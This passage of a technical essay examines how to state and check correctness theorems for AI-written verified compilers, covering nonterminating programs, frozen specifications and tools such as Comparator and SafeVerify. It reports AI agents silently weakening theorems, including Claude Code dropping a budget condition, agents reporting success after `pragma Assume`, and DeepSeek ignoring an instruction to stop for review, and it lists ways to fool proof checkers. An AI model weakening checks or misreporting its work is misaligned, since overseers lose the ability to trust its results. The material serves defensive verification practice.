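  then  there is a memory size m such that C, with m words of memory,
        terminates normally after printing l
```

This statement requires the compiler to produce code that works when there is enough memory. The `quit` compiler fails that requirement on `print 1`, because its output doesn't print 1 however much memory it has. But the statement covers only programs that terminate, and it doesn't specify how much memory they need. It also requires a machine model whose memory can be arbitrarily large, which rules out models with 64-bit addresses.

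### What to require of an AI-written compiler

Anyone who commissions a verified compiler from an agent should ask for a totality theorem as well as a correctness theorem, and should read the definition of well-formedness. If the correctness theorem allows early exits, they should also ask for a theorem that gives the conditions under which early exits can't happen.

The alternative to a totality theorem is an acceptance rate on a test suite that the agent has not seen. Paradigm takes this approach with Solidus, whose theorem guarantees only soundness. If the agent knew the suite, it could write a compiler that stores correct translations of those programs and returns an error for everything else. This compiler would satisfy CompCert's theorem and accept the entire suite.

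A program should count as accepted only if it compiles and its code then runs without a resource error. Otherwise, the `quit` compiler scores 100 percent. The suite also needs to be fairly large. If 300 programs chosen at random all pass, the true acceptance rate for programs of that kind is probably above 99 percent, but a compiler that rejects one program in ten could still accept 20 in a row. The measurement should be repeated whenever the agent changes the compiler, because the correctness proof will still succeed if the compiler starts to reject more programs.

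Projects with a totality theorem need a few such tests too. Axon's theorem starts from a program that has already been parsed, so it would still hold if an unverified parser rejected every source file.

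## What does the theorem say about programs that never terminate?

The statement suggested above for excluding the `quit` compiler covers only programs that terminate. A whole compiler-correctness theorem can have the same limit, which matters most for programs that should run forever, such as servers.

### Two gaps

The smallest server in the small language is `while 1 do print 1`. Here are the forward and backward statements restricted to runs that terminate, where `l` is any finite list of outputs and `C` is the compiled form of `S`:

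```
forward:    if S terminates after printing l,  then C terminates after printing l
backward:   if C terminates after printing l,  then S terminates after printing l
```

The forward statement requires nothing for a program that never terminates. A compiler can satisfy it while replacing every loop whose test is a nonzero constant with `halt`, provided it compiles everything else correctly. Such a loop never finishes, because a loop exits only when its test is 0. A source run that terminates therefore never reaches one, so the compiled run never reaches the added `halt` and the two runs match. Yet this compiler turns the server into a program that stops at once.

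The exemption also covers everything a program does before its endless loop. A compiler could translate `print 7; while 1 do print 1` into code that prints 8 and halts, and the forward statement would still hold.

The backward statement has the opposite gap, since it holds vacuously when the compiled program never terminates. The looping compiler's output never terminates, so that compiler satisfies the statement for every source program, including `print 1`. The halting compiler still does not satisfy it for `print 1`.

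Proving both statements still isn't enough. Suppose that instead of `halt`, the compiler replaces each constant loop with an instruction that jumps to itself. Terminating source runs never reach such a loop, and compiled code that reaches one never terminates, so both statements hold. But the server now runs forever without printing anything. To exclude this compiler, a theorem has to compare the outputs of runs that never terminate.

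CompCert's theorem covers programs that never terminate, because the behaviours it applies to include endless runs and their outputs. If a server's only behaviour is to print 1 forever, its compiled program must do the same.

### Semantics without endless runs

An author can end up with a terminating-only theorem without deciding to. The small language has a step-by-step semantics, known as small-step. A big-step semantics instead relates a program directly to its final result. Its rule for a loop that repeats looks like this:

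```
if    e is not 0 under the values v
and   c, started in v, finishes in v₁ after printing l₁
and   while e do c, started in v₁, finishes in v₂ after printing l₂
then  while e do c, started in v, finishes in v₂ after printing l₁ ++ l₂
```

Leroy and Grall point out in *Coinductive big-step operational semantics* (2008) that ordinary big-step semantics can't distinguish a program that runs forever from one that goes wrong. No finite derivation exists for `while 1 do print 1`, because deriving that the loop finishes requires first deriving that the same loop finishes. None exists for `x := 1 / 0` either. If an author exempts programs without a result in order to exempt those that go wrong, the theorem also won't cover servers, which are meant to run forever.

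Big-step semantics still has advantages. Its rules follow the structure of the program, as a compiler does, and Leroy and Grall report that it makes even fairly complex optimising passes relatively easy to prove correct for terminating programs. An agent that looks for the easiest proof may well choose this style and end up with a theorem that doesn't cover programs that never terminate.

As a partial remedy, *Functional Big-step Semantics* (Owens, Myreen and colleagues, 2016) describes adding rules that give every error an explicit failure result. A program then runs forever exactly when it has no result. But if somebody forgets an error rule, a program that hits that error also has no result and counts as running forever. The definition is also hard to use in proofs, because induction over the rules only applies to programs that have a result.

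### Rules with infinite derivations

Leroy and Grall instead add a second set of rules for running forever, and interpret them coinductively, which means that a derivation may be infinite. For the small language, a loop would need two such rules:

```
while e do c  runs forever from v
    if  e is not 0  and  c runs forever from v

while e do c  runs forever from v
    if  e is not 0  and  c finishes in v₁
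    and  while e do c  runs forever from v₁
```

Applying the second rule again and again gives an infinite derivation for the server. A program now goes wrong if it neither finishes nor runs forever. Leroy and Grall proved in Rocq, for a small functional language, that this definition of an endless run agrees with the small-step one. They also extended the result to semantics that record outputs.

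If a rule is missing, the theorem can exempt programs that never terminate again. Without the second rule above, the server neither finishes nor runs forever according to the semantics, so it counts as going wrong. Leroy and Grall note that a proof that every well-typed program either finishes or runs forever is likely to fail when a rule is missing. In the small language, every program without division should do one or the other, and an agent could be asked to prove this. The drawback is that the extra rules can double the size of a semantics.

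Leroy and Grall also studied a simpler variant that keeps only the ordinary rules and allows infinite derivations for them, and found that it isn't equivalent. In the small language, this variant would let us derive that `while 1 do x := 1` finishes with `x` equal to 5, or to any other number. Each application of the loop rule takes its final values from the next one, and an infinite derivation has no last application to determine them.

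### A machine that stands still

Simulations follow a program step by step, so they can describe endless runs, but they have a gap of their own. Without the falling number that limits stuttering, a simulation that records outputs and has all three clauses can still accept a wrong compiler. Take this program, which runs forever and prints nothing:

```
(while 1 do x := 1); print 8
```

Suppose the compiler deletes the loop, so that the compiled code prints 8 and terminates. The proof can relate every source state inside the loop to the machine state just before the code for `print 8`. Each source step is silent, so the machine can match it by taking no steps. The final clause never applies because the source never finishes. The simulation therefore succeeds, although the compiled program prints a number that the source program never prints. The clauses require the machine to match each source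 step, but they also allow it to take further steps that match nothing in the source's execution. This example is constructed, and no published AI compiler project seems to report one like it.

For a correct compiler, the falling number can be the number of semicolons in the front command. The machine stands still only when the source splits a sequence into its two commands, and each split leaves a front command with fewer semicolons. Other steps may raise the number, but the machine moves during those steps. No such number exists for the deleted loop, because the source keeps returning to the same state.

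Leroy and Grall needed a similar limit when they proved a compiler from their functional language to a stack machine. The code for applying a function begins with the code that computes the function, so the proof moves from the application to the function before the machine has executed anything. Their proof limits the number of consecutive proof steps in which the machine executes nothing, and resets the limit whenever the machine executes an instruction. The limit is the depth to which applications are nested on the left, which is always finite. They could also have made the compiler emit a useless instruction before each application, but they considered that inelegant.

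In their setting, nobody could have left out the limit by accident. Their theorem concludes that the machine takes infinitely many steps, which they define coinductively. Rocq rejects a coinductive proof that relies on its own conclusion before producing a step, so the proof without the limit failed. A project that defines its own simulation relation but doesn't go on to prove such a theorem lacks this protection.

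### Step budgets

The third way to describe endless runs is an interpreter with a step budget, often called a clock or fuel. An ordinary interpreter doesn't terminate when it runs the server, so a proof assistant would normally reject it. Owens and colleagues therefore give the interpreter a budget, which falls by one each time a loop repeats. If a loop has to repeat and the budget is 0, the interpreter stops and reports a timeout. CakeML uses semantics of this kind for all its intermediate languages.

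With this rule, the countdown times out on a budget of 0, 1 or 2 and finishes on any larger one. A timeout on one budget therefore doesn't show that a program runs forever, and the definitions have to consider every budget:

```
terminates:     on some budget, the interpreter finishes normally
runs forever:   on every budget, the interpreter times out
goes wrong:     otherwise
```

A larger budget can only add to what a program has already printed. Owens and colleagues define the output of an endless run as the limit of its outputs over all budgets. This limit is an infinite sequence of 1s for the server and empty for a silent loop, so a theorem that compares these outputs distinguishes the two programs.

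The method was demonstrated on a compiler for a small C-like language with loops. For every program that passes a simple syntax check, the compiled code behaves exactly as the source program does, including running forever. The proof for the first pass took 18 lines, compared with 43 with a coinductive relation. A pass that doesn't change how much budget a program uses preserves timeouts automatically, so endless runs needed no separate proof.

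Budgets also allow two mistakes. An author can treat a timeout as a form of going wrong and exempt it, which gives a terminating-only theorem. Or the theorem can mention timeouts on both sides without connecting the budgets:

```
for every budget f:
  if    S times out on f
  then  there is a budget g such that C times out on g
```

If every program uses at least one unit of budget, every compiled program times out on `g = 0`, including one that halts. A theorem that only says C times out on some `g` whenever S times out on `f` is therefore true of any compiled program C. Requiring `g ≥ f` fixes this. Suppose S runs forever, and choose any budget `n`. S times out on `n`, so C times out on some `g ≥ n`. A program that times out on one budget also times out on every smaller one, so C times out on `n`. Since `n` could be any budget, C runs forever.

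### An AI-written proof that lost its budget condition

In Paraskevopoulou's experiment with CertiCoq, Claude Code removed this condition. The pass in question translates an untyped functional language into administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name. CertiCoq can instead use continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function receives the rest of the computation as an argument. *Compiling with Continuations, Correctly* (Paraskevopoulou and Grover, 2021) had already proved the CPS pass correct, which took human experts several months. Paraskevopoulou had also tried to prove the ANF pass correct by hand, but set the proof aside because it was complex and took too much time.

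Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, first tried to complete an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines. It made some progress and then cycled through similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou had it start from scratch with the CPS proof as a template. The finished proof is almost 50% longer than the 5,294-line template. She divided the work into phases, reviewed the results and occasionally explained a piece of reasoning in ordinary language. For example, Claude's first version of the main theorem was too weak to use inside larger programs, and Claude corrected it after she pointed this out. She changed only two proof commands herself. The project ran for 96 hours, and she did not record how many of them she spent supervising.

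The human CPS proof covers programs that run forever, using the condition `g ≥ f`. This condition is false for the ANF pass. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language (one for the application and two for looking up the variables) but only two after translation. The source program therefore times out on a budget of 2, while the translated program finishes on any budget of 2 or more.

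This means only that the proof needs a weaker condition, not that the ANF pass makes endless programs terminate. For example, `g ≥ f / 2` would be enough for the argument above, because `g` still grows without limit as `f` does. *Compositional Optimizations for CertiCoq* uses a more flexible relation between the resources two programs consume, so it can cover endless runs even when a pass reduces the number of steps. CakeML inserts "tick" instructions that use up budget but do nothing else.

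Claude didn't report the difficulty at first. It removed the condition from the statement and supplied 0 as the target's budget, which made that part of the theorem vacuous, and the proof went through. The change was discovered during the proof of the top-level theorem. If the weakened theorem had been the last one in the development, no later proof would have exposed it. Claude eventually explained why the CPS technique fails here and produced a counterexample, but it could not repair the proof. Paraskevopoulou describes the silent weakening of statements as the most concerning behaviour she observed.

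The final theorem covers only terminating source programs. The paper says so in its introduction, its list of contributions and a subsection on endless runs, but the abstract says only that the proof establishes semantic preservation. In a blog post of April 2026, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou reports that she has since used language models to extend the proof to programs that don't terminate. The work involved some frustration, and she found GPT-5.4 considerably more effective at it than Claude.

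The original limit matters little for CertiCoq's usual input. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function terminates, so a Rocq program that computes a number will finish, and the theorem covers it. The untyped language that the ANF pass takes as input does include programs that never terminate, but ordinary Rocq programs shouldn't produce them. The limit would matter much more if somebody used the pass in a compiler for a language with unrestricted loops. That compiler's end-to-end theorem would have the same limit, because a chain of passes can't guarantee more about nonterminating runs than its weakest pass does.

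### Axon's divergence clause

Axon's theorems cover programs that run forever. According to Rinard, one theorem limits the compiled program to four behaviours: halting, the two error exits already mentioned, and diverging (never terminating). Refinement theorems then state that the source program can show whichever of these behaviours the compiled program shows. This rules out a compiler that turns `x := 1` into an infinite loop, because `x := 1` can't diverge, and one that turns the server into `halt`, because the server can't halt.

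Axon's machine model diverges if, for every number N, it can take N steps without terminating. This definition works when each state has only one possible next step. It would misclassify a machine that first picks any number and then counts down from it, because that machine can take N steps for every N even though each of its runs ends. Owens and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing all of a run's choices before considering every step budget. Axon's source semantics is big-step, so a reader should also check how it defines divergence, since a definition that only requires the absence of a result would include programs that go wrong.

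The refinement theorems compare less of a program's behaviour than CompCert's theorem does. As Rinard describes them, they compare final values when a program halts, but if the compiled program diverges, they require only that the source can diverge too. Axon programs can print, but none of the four behaviours records what they print. By this description, the theorems allow a compiler to turn the server into a loop that prints nothing. Tests that compare printed output would quickly expose such a compiler, at least on the programs they run.

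The next table shows which wrong translations of `while 1 do print 1` each kind of theorem allows.

| Theorem | Halts at once | Runs forever, prints nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, terminating runs only | allowed | allowed |
| Backward, terminating runs only | excluded | allowed |
| Both of these together | excluded | allowed |
| Axon's refinement theorems | excluded | allowed |
| CompCert's theorem | excluded | excluded |

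### When a limit makes a theorem vacuous

Paraskevopoulou's final theorem is limited but not vacuous. If a source program returns `true`, the compiled program must also return `true`, which neither a halting nor a looping compiler would achieve. The weakened version, which lacked the budget condition, still appeared to guarantee something about endless runs, but any compiler would have satisfied that part. Readers can see that the final theorem lacks this guarantee, but in the weakened version they would have had to notice that a single inequality was missing.

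In a compiler for a language people use to write servers, a forward theorem that covers only terminating programs is vacuous for most of the programs that matter, even if the limit is stated in its first sentence. The same theorem is nearly complete for a language like Rocq's. Whether the limit is acceptable therefore depends on which programs people will compile, which can't be determined from the theorem's proof.

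## How can one check that the statement and its definitions have not changed?

In Paraskevopoulou's experiment, the missing budget condition was noticed only because a later proof needed it. No later proof depends on a project's final theorem, so somebody has to compare it with a version that a person approved. Rereading the theorem isn't enough, because its meaning depends on definitions in other files that the agent may have changed.

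Proof assistants store every statement and definition in a form that a program can compare, so checking them against the approved versions is easy to automate. This check detects changes, but it doesn't establish whether the approved statement was strong enough.

### The procedure

1. A person reads and approves the specification files, which hold the theorem statement and every definition its meaning depends on. At this point the proof is a "sorry".
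2. A program computes which definitions the statement reaches. It starts with the names in the statement, adds the names in their types and bodies, and continues until it finds no new ones.
3. The program records the type and body of each of these definitions.
4. The agent writes the compiler and the proofs, and may edit only other files.
5. When the agent has finished, somebody rebuilds the project from clean copies of the approved files.
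6. A program compares the proved statement, and every definition from step 2, with the record.
7. The program lists the axioms that the proof uses and rejects the result if any of them is not on an approved list.

For the small language's theorem `correct`, step 2 finds `comp`, `Safe` and `Refines`, then the behaviours and step rules of both languages, and finally `eval` and the definitions of commands and expressions. It doesn't reach the simulation relation or the lemmas, so the agent can change those freely. If step 2 reaches a file nobody has read, the person has to go back to step 1.

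Step 4 mainly saves work. If an agent edits an approved file anyway, the later steps still detect the edit, but by then the agent may have spent days proving the wrong theorem.

### A change two imports away

Suppose the source language and the theorem are in three files:

```
Arith.lean                             eval
Source.lean     imports Arith.lean     Step, Behaves, Safe, Refines
Correct.lean    imports Source.lean    theorem correct
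```

The compiler has an optimisation that replaces a constant divided by a larger constant with 0, so `3 / 7` becomes 0. This is right for positive numbers. But `(0 - 9) / 4` is -2, and since -9 is less than 4, the optimisation turns it into 0. The proof gets stuck on negative numbers, and the agent edits one line of `Arith.lean`, where `m` and `n` are the values of the two operands:

```
approved:   if n = 0 then none else some (m.tdiv n)
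changed:    if n = 0 ∨ m < 0 then none else some (m.tdiv n)
```

Dividing a negative number now has no value, so any program that does it goes wrong and the theorem does not cover it. The proof succeeds even though the compiled form of `print (0 - 9) / 4` prints 0.

A text diff of `Correct.lean` is empty. Lean's `#check correct` prints the same statement because it doesn't show definitions, and the list of axioms is also unchanged. Even the countdown still meets every hypothesis, since it only divides 6 by positive numbers. A diff of the whole repository does contain the changed line, but a reviewer would have to find it among the agent's other changes and know that `eval` is part of what `correct` means, which step 2 shows.

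This example is hypothetical, and no published AI compiler project seems to report an edit quite like it. But Rinard observed his agent weakening statements when proofs became difficult, and that habit would be enough to produce such an edit.

### Comparator

The *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, documents a tool for steps 5 to 7. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built the tool to judge proofs by AI systems in a mathematics competition. The user supplies a challenge file containing the approved statement with a "sorry" in place of its proof, and the agent supplies a solution file. A configuration file names the theorems and the permitted axioms.

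Comparator builds the challenge and solution files in a sandbox and exports the results. It then checks that every declaration used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the whole solution. Users can also have a second, independent kernel check the solution. Before the tool's release, its developer Henrik Böving told Rute (2025, *FRO's new verifier*) that the core of the check had 176 lines, and that he had just checked a recent proof about an Erdős problem in 20 seconds on one processor core.

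The guarantee rests on several assumptions, and two of them matter a lot for compilers. The first is that everything the challenge file imports is trustworthy. If the challenge imports the agent's working copy of `Source.lean`, both sides get the changed `eval`, and Comparator finds no difference:

| Where the challenge gets `eval` | Result for the changed division |
|---|---|
| From the agent's working copy | accepted |
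| From approved files, restored before the check | the agent's proof no longer compiles |
| From its own text, with no project imports | rejected, because `eval` differs |

The comparison is still needed after the approved files are restored, because the agent's solution could ignore them and import its own file, which defines `eval`, `Step` and the rest under the same names. Everything would compile, and only the comparison would show that the theorem is about a different language. The simplest arrangement is a self-contained challenge file. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion about checking other people's proofs, one Lean user recommends challenge files that import nothing outside Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, because they give everyone a clear target.

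The second assumption is that nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine. Lean can run code from a file while compiling it, so a hostile solution could alter the challenge before the check begins. An agent compiles its own files as it works, so the final check should run on a machine the agent has never used.

The Lean Language Reference's advice on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead. A simpler check may be enough for honest attempts. An AI agent that takes a shortcut isn't necessarily hostile, but it seems safer to treat its work as possibly malicious. Rute points out that a model trained on feedback from Lean could learn to switch off the kernel's check if that makes a proof pass, possibly without anyone noticing. He also lists two other tricks: adding fake theorems to Lean's environment,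 and using a local type class instance to change the meaning of a notation, and so of a theorem, without changing the theorem's text. Böving thinks Comparator's design prevents all three.

### The compiler is part of the statement

`comp` appears in the statement of `correct`, so step 2 reaches it, but the agent is supposed to write it. Comparator handles this with a definition hole, a definition that the challenge leaves open:

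```
def comp : Cmd → Except String Code := sorry

theorem correct : ∀ S C, comp S = .ok C → Safe S → Refines C S := sorry
theorem total   : ∀ S, WellFormed S → ∃ C, comp S = .ok C := sorry
```

Because the configuration lists `comp` as a hole, Comparator allows the agent's `comp` to have any body, as long as it has the right name and type and uses no other axioms. The documentation warns that people can game many such challenges, and that somebody must always check what fills the hole. Its example asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself.

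In a compiler project, the rejecting compiler could fill the hole if the challenge contained only `correct`. The theorem `total` excludes it. There is also a stranger candidate:

```
noncomputable def comp (S : Cmd) : Except String Code :=
  if h : ∃ C, Refines C S then .ok (Classical.choose h)
  else .error "no correct translation"
```

This definition selects a correct translation if one exists, but gives no method for finding it. Its correctness proof takes a few lines and needs only Lean's standard axioms. Judging by its documentation, Comparator would accept this `comp` and its proof of `correct`, although nobody can compile a program with it. Trying to run it on one program exposes the problem immediately.

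The function in the theorem can also differ from the function that runs. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute makes compiled code use a different function from the one the proofs are about, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the two agree. An agent could use it to prove `correct` about a slow, simple compiler while shipping a faster one that is wrong. Wang and colleagues' port of CompCert to Lean also replaces slow functions, but it uses the `csimp` attribute, which requires a proof that each replacement equals the original.

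### SafeVerify, leanchecker and Rocq

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes an older tool of the same kind, which compares two compiled files. Each declaration in the target file must have a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and each definition must also have the same body. SafeVerify allows only the three standard axioms and rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. It doesn't check for `implemented_by`, and its documentation suggests searching the source text for it.

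SafeVerify compares only the declarations in the target file itself, so it would miss the change to `eval` if both files imported `Arith.lean`. All the approved definitions therefore have to be in the target file. Its treatment of holes also has a trap. If a definition in the target depends on a "sorry", its body may change, and this includes definitions that are complete but mention an incomplete one:

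```
def CompilerCorrect : Prop :=
  ∀ S C, comp S = .ok C → Safe S → Refines C S

theorem correct : CompilerCorrect := sorry
```

`CompilerCorrect` mentions `comp`, which is still a "sorry", so the agent can redefine `CompilerCorrect` as `True` and SafeVerify will accept it. The documented fix is to make the open function an argument. `CompilerCorrect` would take any compiler `f` as input, and the theorem would be `CompilerCorrect comp`. The definition of `CompilerCorrect` would then no longer depend on a "sorry", so SafeVerify would require its body to stay the same. Comparator doesn't have this problem, because its configuration lists the holes by name.

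A third tool, lean4checker, only runs the declarations in a compiled file through the kernel again. This detects theorems that somebody added to Lean's environment without a valid proof. With the `--fresh` option, it rechecks the imports too. According to Reservoir's *Deprecated* notice for the old package, the tool has come with Lean since version 4.28.0, under the name `leanchecker`. It does not compare the file with an approved statement, so it would accept the changed `eval` and a theorem whose statement had become `True`.

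Reservoir's *lean eval*, a set of proof problems for AI systems, is a practical model for separating the solver's files from the trusted ones. The solver controls `Submission.lean` and any helper files. The trusted files are the challenge, a fixed bridge that connects the solver's theorem to it, the Comparator configuration and the build file. The configuration and build file need as much protection as the theorem, because the configuration lists the permitted axioms and the build file determines what Lean builds.

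In Rocq, a module type can perform some of Comparator's checks. It lists definitions with their bodies and theorems with their statements, and Rocq accepts an agent's module as an instance only if the module's contents match that list. The module type can give only the compiler's type, which leaves the agent free to define the compiler. Here too, anything the module type imports must come from clean copies. Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk`, rechecks compiled files and can list their axioms, as `Print Assumptions` does for a single theorem.

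Large Rocq proofs can also need a comparison while they are being written. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) describe having to split very large proofs across agents. A tool copied an unfinished goal into a separate file, where another agent proved it. A marker in the original proof held a hash of the goal, which showed whether the goal and its copy still matched. In the finished proofs, an ordinary use of the proved lemma replaced each marker, so Rocq itself checked that the lemma matched the goal.

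### CompCert4Lean

The largest published test of freezing in an AI-written compiler project is the port of CompCert. One expert directed it, and AI agents completed it in about six weeks, from 11 August to 24 September 2026. They divided the development into 166 units, of which 154 corresponded to CompCert's own modules and 12 supplied shared definitions. The agents translated definitions and statements first and kept a list of all 4,908 obligations still to prove.

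Before the main proof work, other agents audited the translation against the Rocq original. In the first audit, they found the 1,091 statements that had become `True`. They also found that the file at the root of the build imported none of the translated modules. The build had compiled only that file, so its success was no evidence about the translation. Searching the compiled project for the expected theorems by name would have revealed this immediately.

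To repair the theorems, the expert tentatively suggested replacing each `True` with a "sorry". An agent objected that the exact statements had to be restored and only their proofs could stay open, each visibly marked with a "sorry". Replacing a statement with "sorry" would leave nothing definite to prove.

The audit that found these statements was the first of eleven broad rounds of review. At the peak, 104 units had at least one finding that the reviewers classed as critical, either a defect or missing evidence that the translation was faithful. One such unit remained after the last broad round. The agents' findings included missing conditions in step rules and hidden default settings.

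One later finding was about a translated definition that was logically equivalent to the original but written differently. The original defines membership in a list, up to a given notion of equality, with one rule for an element that matches the head of the list and another for an element that belongs to the tail. The translation defined it as "some element of the list is equal to this one". Proofs elsewhere relied on the two rules, so the agents restored them. Such a difference can break proofs but can't weaken the final theorem. A tool that compares definitions exactly would still have reported it.

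Wang and colleagues couldn't use such a tool to compare their Lean definitions with the Rocq originals, because the two systems store definitions differently and some definitions had to change. CompCert represents a program's endless output as an infinite data structure, which Lean's built-in definitions don't support. The agents instead used a function that gives the output at position 0, 1, 2 and so on. They had to prove that this representation supports CompCert's arguments about endless runs. They also had to check every place that compares two such outputs, because Rocq and Lean treat equality of infinite data differently.

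Once no critical finding was open, the statements were fixed targets. The acceptance check for new proofs had four conditions:

- the theorem has exactly the type on the list
- all existing definitions and proofs are unchanged
- the project builds
- the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three

This check is stricter than comparing only the final theorem, because it also protects the intermediate definitions. That suits a port, which is meant to keep all of CompCert's structure. It also lets many agents work in parallel, since no agent can change a definition that another is using. If an agent finished only two of its four assigned proofs, the project could still keep those two.

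At the freeze, 170 obligations already had proofs. Agents then proved another 4,267 automatically. The expert stopped that process with 471 left and guided further sessions file by file until none remained, but did not supply any proof ideas.

Only two problems forced the agents to reopen a frozen definition or statement. One was the theorem that had lost its format assumptions, and the other was a function that converts numbers between floating-point formats. The agents found that converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0, because the function didn't adjust the number to the new format. They proved in Lean that four of the listed theorems were false, which met the project's rule that only a counterexample could reopen a statement.

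Both defects had survived all the reviews, so other errors may have too. These may include errors that make a theorem too weak, and proof work wouldn't expose those.

### What the review cost

Wang and colleagues recorded 83.5 billion tokens of model usage. Review and repair took about 59 percent, more than twice the roughly 27 percent used by the automatic proof work, which proved most of the statements. These records are incomplete, since roughly 3,000 sessions have no token counts. The third round found the last problem whose repair affected many other files. Wang and colleagues now think they might have stopped earlier, though nobody could have known that at the time.

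Wang and colleagues didn't complete the review they had planned. In the final review round on the list of obligations, 25 units had no accepted result. After a limited repair and recheck, the expert waived two remaining gates, which were a complete cycle of reviews and an external final review of the whole development. Wang and colleagues report both gates as waived, not passed.

The people involved also read less than step 1 of the procedure requires. Agents did the audits, and of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 were about organising the work and three gave technical direction. Relying on agents is easier to defend for a port, because many experts have read CompCert's definitions and the agents only had to establish that the translation matched them. The agents' approval would mean much less for a compiler written from scratch.

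A new compiler also needs far less review, because its final theorem doesn't depend on the intermediate languages. The port's reviewers had to examine all 166 units because one of their goals was to preserve CompCert's internal structure.

### Changing the compiler under a fixed theorem

Once the theorem is fixed, agents can rewrite the compiler without anyone having to reread it. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving three models 24 hours each to make compiled programs faster, once in the Lean version and once in the original Rocq version. The agents had to keep the correctness theorem and its assumptions.

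GPT-6-astra made the largest changes. In Lean, it changed 2,833 lines and added three optimisations with new correctness proofs: loop unrolling, instruction scheduling, and a transformation that copies code so that separate paths through a program stay separate. Compared with the original CompCert, its Lean compiler reduced the running time of 29 small programs by 11.7 percent, and its Rocq compiler reduced it by 2.3 percent. Some of the Lean gain predates the campaign, because the starting Lean compiler already produced slightly faster programs. There was only one campaign per model and system, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to Lean.

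The 2,833 changed lines don't affect what a reader has to check, because they belong to the compiler and its proof, and the semantics of C and of assembly stayed the same.

However, the set of programs the compiler accepts can still change. One version by the model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash rearranged blocks of code and could no longer compile SQLite, a large database program, because the new arrangement failed a check inside the compiler. The theorem allows such a rejection, and the failure appeared only in a benchmark run. DeepSeek fixed the problem in the next version it kept.

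DeepSeek's runs also showed that a model may not follow its instructions. In both runs, the model came across records of earlier optimisation work and continued, although its instructions were to stop for review in that case. An instruction not to edit the specification files could fail in the same way, so the comparison at the end matters more than the instruction.

### Mistakes in the approved version

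Freezing the statement and its definitions also preserves any mistakes in them. If the approved `eval` had given negative division no value from the start, Comparator would have rejected an agent's correction of it. Rute expects challenge files to contain mistakes "a large number of times". He also notes that many proofs never had a challenge file, so somebody has to extract one from the finished work. Böving warns against generating this file automatically from an AI's output, because the whole check depends on trusting it.

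For a short enough theorem, Rute suggests writing the statement again independently and using the existing proof to prove the new version. For a compiler, a person could write a fresh definition of `Refines` and ask the agent to derive the new theorem from the one it already proved. Such a proof also allows any difference between the two versions that doesn't affect the meaning. Comparator, by contrast, requires definitions to match symbol for symbol, and Rute notes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that tools of this kind sometimes reject a solution over extremely minor differences in syntax.

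Some specifications have to change while the proof is under way. For example, Axon's machine model needed corrections after tests on a real processor, and Solidus's semantics is still changing as people find errors in it. A project therefore needs a way to allow necessary changes to frozen definitions without letting an agent change them merely to escape a difficult proof.

Shlyakhtun and colleagues used a workable method in their project on liblzma, a widely used compression library written in C. They had agents prove that 22 functions of its decoder are memory-safe and match a mathematical model. People reviewed and approved every model and specification. An agent was allowed to add lemmas in its own proof file, but not to change a definition, a theorem statement or a function's specification. If it believed that a goal was unprovable, it had to stop, propose one specific change, and explain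 why the change was unavoidable and why it was true of the C code.

In one case, a loop invariant (a condition that must hold at the start of every round) allowed a combination of two states that the C program can never reach. The agent working on the loop explained why the combination was impossible and proposed a stronger invariant, but didn't apply it. The specification's owner approved the change. Agents then had to prove the stronger invariant at nine places in the code, and the proof succeeded. The rule in CompCert4Lean is similar, but it relies on a counterexample that the kernel has checked. Here a person has to judge the change because the agent's evidence is an argument about the program.

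A person who approves such a change needs to see what else it affects. Comparing the compiled versions shows every definition whose type or body has changed, while a text diff shows the edited lines. Leaff compares two versions of a Lean library this way. Both must be compiled with the same version of Lean, because compiled files from different versions are unlikely to be compatible (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). A project that upgrades Lean should therefore rebuild its approved files with the new version before making the comparison.

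*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents had more freedom. The project produced security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada made for verification. The agent wrote the specifications as well as the code, and a person reviewed them. When it couldn't prove some of the required conditions in an early version, it told the prover to assume them, with the command `pragma Assume`, and reported success. Philipp noticed and prohibited this use of the command. The agent later marked many parts of the code as outside the scope of verification, which had much the same effect. An automatic ban on such markings was impractical because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside that scope.

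A list of permitted exclusions would have helped there, in the same way as a list of permitted axioms. It would not have exposed an error in the project's implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, where the agent swapped two inputs in the formula that derives the encryption keys. No specification included the formula, so every proof succeeded, and a comparison with the approved specifications would have found nothing wrong. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

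## How can one test whether an unchanged statement says enough?

An approved statement can be too weak from the start, and keeping it unchanged preserves the weakness, so somebody also has to test what the statement requires. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, similarly advises that the claim that Lean checked a proof is informative, but that people have to run some tests first if an AI wrote the Lean code. According to the post, nobody has yet done this systematically for many such results, including the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code.

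Most of the tests for a compiler theorem don't need a finished compiler, so a project can run them when a person approves the statement, before agents spend weeks on the proof.

### Running known programs in the semantics

The simplest test is to prove what a few programs do. Here `finishes l` is the behaviour of printing the list `l` and terminating:

```
theorem runs : countdown ⇓ finishes [2, 3, 6]
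theorem only : ∀ B, countdown ⇓ B → B = finishes [2, 3, 6]
```

Nobody can prove `runs` if the semantics lacks a rule that the countdown needs, or if `eval` is still a placeholder. `only` fails if the semantics allows too many behaviours. For example, if `⇓` held between every program and every behaviour, `runs` would be true, but every program could go wrong, so CompCert's form of the theorem would cover none of them.

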